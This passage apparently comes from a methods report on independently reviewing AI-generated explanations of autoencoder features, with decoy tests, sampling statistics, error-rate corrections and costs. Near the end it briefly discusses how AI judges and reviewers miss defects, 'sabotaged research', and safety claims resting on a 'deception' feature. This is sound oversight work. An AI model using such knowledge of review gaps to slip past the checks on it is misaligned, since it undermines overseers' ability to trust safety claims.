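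Shuffling also solves the leakage problem if two reviewers share the work. The first reviewer sees half of the explanations paired with their own features and the other half shuffled among that half's features. The second reviewer sees the halves reversed. Each explanation then appears once as a true explanation and once as a decoy, so reviewers can't use its wording or length to tell which it is. The organiser still has to check whether any shuffled explanation happens to fit its new feature, since a large autoencoder may have several features that respond to nearly the same thing.

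Shuffled explanations are a weak test because most of them are very easy to reject. For example, the explanation "the phrase 'so far'" doesn't fit any passage about fractions. Denamganaï found a large gap between easy and hard comparisons, using an autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. The winning text in each comparison was the one from which the reconstructor produced a closer match to the real activation. The true account beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against accounts with one altered claim, it won 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so chance (50%) is within the margin of error.

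This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that a text can identify an activation without explaining it, but the task may be easier than the 60.2% suggests. Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original text was true. If Lek and colleagues' confabulation rates apply to this autoencoder too, many of the edits would have replaced one false detail with another, and the judge would have had no true version to choose. The result also doesn't predict how people would do, since a person could have read the conversation and looked the answer up.

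A sensible batch would include a few shuffled explanations and a larger number of subtle decoys. A reviewer who accepts shuffled ones probably isn't reading the evidence, so the rest of their answers are hardly worth analysing. Rejecting all the shuffled ones shows only basic attention, as passing the obvious catch trials did in the vision experiments.

### Errors that nobody has thought of

Decoys test only for errors their makers imagined. Even the count of 50 Delphi explanations has this limit, because Parkhamchuk and Payne could record only the failures they recognised. If a feature responds to a pattern people have no word for, an explanation could miss it completely and still look fine to everyone who checks.

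The organiser can measure part of this gap. Suppose tests confirm 30 errors in AI explanations over several months, and six of them don't fit any recipe in use. The catch rate on decoys then doesn't measure how well reviewers catch at least a fifth of the errors found, and the organiser should write new recipes based on those six. Reviewers' written reasons for rejecting explanations can also help narrow the gap, as can decoys written by several people working independently.

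Another option is to look for errors without specifying their form in advance. Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for places where each neuron activated, then checked whether the explanation covered them. This can expose kinds of mistakes that nobody had listed. For example, a neuron said to respond to days of the week might also activate on an unrelated word. The search tests only claims about when a component is active, so it would miss a wrong account of how the model uses that component.

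## What independent review costs and how to sample

A language model can now write an explanation for a few cents or less, but having an expert review it properly costs several dollars. An organiser with hundreds of thousands of explanations therefore has to review a sample. What the organiser can learn from the sample depends on its size, how they choose it and how often the reviewers make mistakes.

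### Prices for machines and people

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

The price of a single-pass explanation depends on how much text goes in and out of the language model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses this formula:

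cost per feature = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

The choice of model can affect the cost more than anything else. The same paper estimated that describing all the features in one GPT-2 collection would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o.

Agents use more tokens than single-pass methods because they call the model repeatedly. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, a single-pass explanation took one call and 727 tokens, while the agent took 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens. Automatic evaluation also uses tokens. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), it accounted for 86% of the tokens used to write and evaluate explanations.

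| Source of the price | What it buys | Per feature | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, with Llama 3.1 | Single-pass explanation | $0.0009 | $87 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery*, with GPT-4o mini | Agent's explanation | $0.0061 | $610 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | Explanation and automatic evaluation | $0.0235 | $2,350 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Agent's explanation | $0.39–$1.70 | $39,000–$170,000 |
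| Expert at $70 an hour | Ten-minute independent review | $11.67 | $1.17 million |

The two agents' prices are closer than they look. The first paper also estimates a cost of $0.124 per feature with the more expensive GPT-5.4. But the same method gives $0.0019 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the measured cost. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is too low by the same factor, the true cost would be about $0.41, within Parkhamchuk and Payne's range. Khan and colleagues spent a similar amount, $0.40 to $1.76, to have an agent explain a whole circuit, though their circuits came from very small networks.

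The $70 hourly rate is what Kim and colleagues paid their experts, and the ten minutes per explanation is an assumption. Those experts needed less than a minute to judge a ready-made explanation, but participants in the image study described earlier took about 25 minutes to name and test two features. Writing down a hypothesis first may add little time, since the veterinary radiologists who did so took about as long as those who didn't.

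Reviewing 100,000 explanations at ten minutes each would take 16,667 hours, or more than eight working years. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take 67 hours and cost about $4,700.

### What a random sample can show

If reviewers never made mistakes and found that 38% of the 400 explanations were false, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 400)

or about 4.8 percentage points. The margin would be almost the same for a batch of 10,000 as for a batch of a million, because it depends mainly on the size of the sample. Parkhamchuk and Payne's 38% came from only 50 explanations, so its interval runs from about 26% to 52%.

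A sample with no errors doesn't show that the batch has none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n explanations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3/n

For 400 explanations, the limit is 0.75%. A batch of 100,000 could still contain up to 750 false explanations.

This limit assumes that reviewers recognise every false explanation they see. If they catch only a share c of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × c), or about 1.1% for a catch rate of 70%. If they catch none, there is no limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked conversations in which another AI handled transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so no formula could have recovered them from its output.

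### How many decoys a catch rate needs

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 decoys has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be much lower. A standard interval for a proportion, known as the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of decoys and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. More decoys narrow it slowly:

| Decoys caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
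|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 of 250 | 75% to 84% |

Twenty decoys are enough to identify a reviewer who approves nearly everything, but too few to distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. If one reviewer catches 70% of decoys and another catches 80%, each would have to review about 290 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per decoy, that is about 48 hours of work per person. Few organisers will want to pay for this, so most will settle for a single catch rate pooled across reviewers.

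### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The share of explanations that reviewers reject isn't the share that are false, because they miss some false explanations and reject some true ones. If e is the true error rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

flag rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

Rearranging this gives

e = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. It is the formula from the discussion of seeded bugs, written with rates instead of counts. If reviewers reject 20% of explanations, with a false alarm rate of 10% and a catch rate of 70%, the estimated share of false explanations is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or about 17%.

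The result looks precise only because the catch rate and false alarm rate are treated as known. Suppose they came from the batch in the first section, in which the reviewer caught 14 of 20 decoys and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 true explanations. Changing one rate at a time across its 95% interval gives:

| Rate | Its interval | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 48% to 85% | 26% to 13% |
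| False alarm rate | 5% to 18.5% | 23% to 3% |

The false alarm rate matters more here, even though the organiser measured it on four times as many items. Most explanations in the batch are true, so a small change in how often reviewers reject true ones has a large effect on total rejections.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all the sources of uncertainty. With r for the flag rate, n for the number of explanations sampled, D for the number of decoys and T for the number of known true explanations, the standard error is approximately

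√[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/T + e² c(1 − c)/D ] / (c − f)

For a sample of 400, this gives a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points and a 95% interval from 4% to 29%. Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples gives 3.5% to 30%. The organiser could report that some of the explanations are false, but little more.

The formula also helps to decide how many test items of each kind to use. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten of each, and using the results to decide how many more of each to add. With the rates above, the best ratio is about 3.3 known true explanations for every decoy. The batch of 80 true explanations and 20 decoys was therefore close to the best ratio but too small.

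*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a comparison between two conditions in a language-model evaluation, with 48 checked items per condition. The interval for the corrected difference, −15 to +20 percentage points, was also too wide to show which condition was better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the catch rate and false alarm rate are close together. The auditors of sabotaged research described earlier had a catch rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 31%. The correction divides by the difference, 0.20, which multiplies any error in the flag rate by five, so an error of three percentage points would put the estimate off by 15. With reviewers like these, improving the review procedure would be better than enlarging the sample.

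Like the seeding method, the correction assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 50% of real errors, the true error rate in the example is 25%, not 17%, and the interval doesn't account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) openly makes a similar assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, and the researchers varied both rates at random 10,000 times to see how much their conclusions changed. But none of the test pairs had two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on such pairs.

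Because of the prevalence effect, the organiser should also measure both rates in the same queue as the real explanations.

### Quick review of many and careful review of a few

In two-stage sampling, reviewers check a large sample quickly with the AI explanation in view. Other reviewers then check a random subset of it by the slower independent-first procedure. The careful results correct the quick ones:

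estimate = careful rate in the subset + λ × (quick rate overall − quick rate in the subset)

Suppose quick reviewers reject 20% of 2,000 explanations. Careful reviewers examine 200 of these and find that 26% are false, while the quick reviewers had rejected 23% of the same 200. The subset seems to contain slightly more bad explanations than the full sample, so the 26% is probably a little high. Subtracting the full 3-point difference between the quick reviewers' two rejection rates (λ = 1) lowers the estimate to 23%. The organiser chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is smaller when quick and careful judgments agree less. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* covers a version of this method called PPI++.

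How much the quick stage helps depends on ρ, the correlation between quick and careful judgments. With N quick reviews and n careful ones, and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N

If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 quick reviews make the 200 careful ones as informative as about 258. But at 50 seconds each, the quick reviews take 28 hours, enough time for another 167 careful reviews. The organiser would do better to skip the quick stage unless ρ is above about 0.7. Quick reviews by people can still help find errors to fix, even though they are an inefficient way to estimate an error rate.

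Automatic scores are a much cheaper first stage. At the prices in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, scoring 10,000 explanations costs less than $235, the price of about 20 careful reviews. Even if the scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the results of careful review, using them would make 600 careful reviews as informative as about 656.

The subset for careful review has to be chosen at random and include explanations that the quick reviewers accepted, unlike the closer inspection in Kim and colleagues' study. Different people should do the careful review, since the quick reviewers have already seen the AI explanations.

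Two-stage sampling treats the careful judgment as the truth, but careful reviewers can also make mistakes, so the organiser still needs decoys and known true explanations to measure their error rates. The organiser can sometimes reuse these error rates for a new explainer, if its errors are similar and reviewers behave the same way. But the subset for careful review has to come from each new batch.

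### Grouping explanations by stakes and disagreement

Reviewers who use a simple random sample spend most of their effort on ordinary explanations. Financial auditors have a similar problem. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, auditors should individually examine every item for which sampling would be too risky. They can then divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample from each group.

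The organiser should choose which AI explanations to examine individually according to their stakes, and can sensibly group the rest by whether explainers disagree. To find disagreement, the organiser has two or more AI systems explain each feature separately and compares the results. Kim and colleagues did this with three explainers and three automatic scores, treating agreement among them as a sign of reliability.

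Agreement between explainers is only a rough guide, because language models can miss the same things. For example, several explainers could easily give the same wrong answer for a feature that is better described by its effect on the output. The organiser therefore still needs to sample the explanations they agree on, perhaps at a lower rate.

Kim and colleagues' experts spent about two hours each labelling features, at a total cost of around $420, and a classifier extended their labels to all 16,384 features. The software first recommended typical features, then ones that were difficult for the classifier, and finally ones that several classifiers labelled differently. This is a good way to train a classifier cheaply, but the share of false explanations among features chosen for their difficulty will probably be higher than in the whole set, so the organiser shouldn't report it as the overall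 error rate.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines grouping with two-stage sampling. It corrects the automatic judgments separately in each group, which is more precise than a single correction when the automatic judge is more accurate on some groups than others. For example, an AI judge might be reliable on features for single words but poor on features for tone.

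Dropping a group entirely saves money but loses information. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used an AI to judge features of a model that predicts protein structures. Judging 141 features cost $28.76 and produced about 17 discoveries. Judging only those that reappeared in separately trained autoencoders would have cost $2.94 but produced only about nine. For the full set of 2,048 features, this filter would cut the cost from about $420 to $43. The filter is good value for finding a few interesting features, but for estimating an error rate, judging a small sample of the features it removes would be worth the extra money.

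### Crowdsourcing and importance sampling

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported that online workers could evaluate 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $720. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), put the cost at $2,160, or $2.16 per pair, because it used three raters instead of two and 180 images per neuron instead of 90. It also reported a higher rater error rate, 23% instead of 13%.

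The neurons came from vision models. For each one, raters saw an explanation such as "lizard" and selected the images that contained a lizard. The researchers calculated the correlation between their selections and the neuron's activations. This tests an explanation on images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, whereas most earlier studies showed raters only the images that activated it most.

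Random sampling works badly here because most concepts are rare. If 50 of 50,000 images contain a lizard, a random sample of 180 images will contain no lizards about 84% of the time, and the correlation can't be estimated. Labelling every image would cost about $600 per pair. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use model-guided importance sampling:

1. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, estimates whether each image contains the concept.
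2. The software picks images with a probability proportional to |a × c|, where a is the neuron's activation and c is SigLIP's estimate, both measured as distances from their averages. It picks a fifth of the images at random in case SigLIP is wrong.
3. Each image receives a weight of p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a purely random sample and q is its actual chance.

The weights remove the bias from showing raters so many lizard images. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. Drawing a fifth of the images at random also keeps any weight from exceeding five, so a single unlikely image can't dominate the result.

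This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. A better way of combining the raters' answers saved another factor of three. Suppose 5% of images contain the concept, raters are wrong 23% of the time, and two of three raters select an image. A majority vote would count the concept as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 15%, or 66% if all three select the image. The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so it would overstate the certainty of the result for an image that misleads everyone.

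The savings from importance sampling depend on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images per neuron, importance sampling cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for the concepts that SigLIP recognised best, according to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*. For those it could barely recognise, the error was still about 27%. The concepts that SigLIP recognises poorly are presumably also among the most likely to have bad explanations.

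The researchers' preferred way of combining answers uses SigLIP's estimate instead of a fixed 5%, and this may have affected their main result. Linear Explanations came first, and the version they tested was trained on labels that SigLIP produced. With SigLIP's estimates, its average correlation on one of the two vision models was 0.245, compared with 0.157 for the runner-up. With the fixed 5%, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be chance. Linear Explanations may well be the best method, but the human ratings alone support that conclusion much less strongly. Organisers who want an independent check should keep the AI's opinion out of the final judgment, even if they use it to choose the sample.

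Using the AI only to choose the sample is straightforward. Suppose an AI judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 explanations as doubtful. The organiser could review a random 10% of the flagged explanations and a random 2% of the rest. To estimate the total number of false explanations, the organiser would then count each false one found in the flagged group as ten and each one found in the rest as 50.

Online workers are cheap, but they can't replace experts for every explanation. According to the supplement, these workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. For example, most people can recognise a lizard, but far fewer could judge an explanation about Python syntax.

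### A batch of 10,000 explanations

Suppose an organiser has 10,000 AI explanations and 200 hours of expert time, worth $14,000. Writing and scoring the explanations with two separate AI systems costs about $500 more. The team plans to rely on 60 of the explanations in a safety report. Of the remaining 9,940, the two systems agree on 7,000 and disagree on 2,940.

| Task | Explanations | Minutes each | Hours |
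|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 60 critical ones, with two reviewers for each | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare 60 decoys and 140 known true explanations | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Review the decoys and known true explanations | 200 | 10 | 33 |
| Review a random sample from each of the other groups | 580 | 10 | 97 |

Preparation takes a quarter of the budget, because someone has to test that each decoy is false and each supposedly true explanation is true. The organiser mixes these 200 items with the real explanations. Reviewers catch 48 of the 60 decoys (80%) and wrongly reject 14 of the 140 true explanations (10%), so the corrected estimate of the share of false explanations in each group is (flag rate − 0.10)/0.70.

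| Group | Total | Reviewed | Rejected | Corrected error rate | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers agree | 7,000 | 350 | 56 (16%) | 8.6% | 600 |
| Explainers disagree | 2,940 | 230 | 92 (40%) | 42.9% | 1,260 |

An estimated 1,860 of the 9,940 explanations are false, or 18.7%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 27% (roughly 1,100 to 2,600 explanations). Adding up the rejections without correcting them would have given 23.1%.

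Grouping the explanations barely narrowed this interval. It mainly helped by showing the organiser where most of the errors are. The interval for the group with disagreement is about 31% to 55%, so those explanations need checking before use. Reviewing all of them would take 490 hours. Having an agent rewrite them would cost between $1,100 and $5,000 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, but their agent scored no better than the simpler pipeline. On a small budget, the best option is probably to publish these explanations with a warning.

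More than half of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. If the organiser had another 58 hours, preparing and reviewing 140 more known true explanations would reduce the margin of error from 7.9 to 6.8 points. Reviewing 350 more explanations from the batch in that time would reduce it only to 7.4. All these figures assume that reviewers perform equally well on features where the explainers agree and features where they disagree. If the features where they disagree are also harder for people, the estimate for that group could be badly wrong. Including decoys for both kinds of feature would help to check this, though 60 decoys are too few to measure the difference well.

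### Explanations on which a safety claim rests

An average error rate is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is true, especially one picked because it looked important. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 explanations are false, and a researcher searches them for the word "deception". Three features do respond to deception, and their explanations contain the word. If 1% of the 200 false explanations also contain it, the search returns five results, two of which are false. The error rate among the results is 40%, compared with 2% overall.

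Claims that depend on several explanations are even less certain. If a safety argument depends on ten explanations, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 82%. Reviewing a random sample is unlikely to fix this, because a sample of 400 from 10,000 explanations has only a 4% chance of including any particular one.

An explanation needs its own independent review if a safety claim depends on it and no other evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because a "planning to deceive" feature stayed off during testing. If the feature actually responds to fictional villains, the argument fails. But if the developer uses the feature only to choose which conversations to read, and people then judge the conversations themselves, a false explanation wastes the readers' time without making the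 conclusion false. The organiser can review only a sample of such explanations.

Reviewing the critical explanations rarely takes enough of the budget to justify skipping it. In the worked batch, reviewing each of the 60 critical explanations twice took a tenth of the budget. If these explanations are false as often as the others, about 11 of them are false. One reviewer with an 80% catch rate would miss about two. With two such reviewers, fewer than one on average would get past both if their mistakes were independent, though a convincing explanation could fool both. The two reviewers would also wrongly reject about nine true explanations between them, so the team needs time to settle these cases with new tests.

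If a safety claim rests on thousands of explanations, reviewing them all may be impossible. The developer would then have to narrow the claim or find evidence that doesn't depend on the explanations, such as tests of the model's behaviour. Reviewing only a sample would mean accepting that some of the explanations are probably false.

Even complete review has limits. PCAOB warns that auditors can examine every transaction and still fail to recognise an error, and that checking recorded items can't reveal unrecorded ones. The second limit applies to a claim that a model has no feature for deception. Reviewers could confirm every explanation in the batch, and the autoencoder might still have failed to separate out a deception feature.
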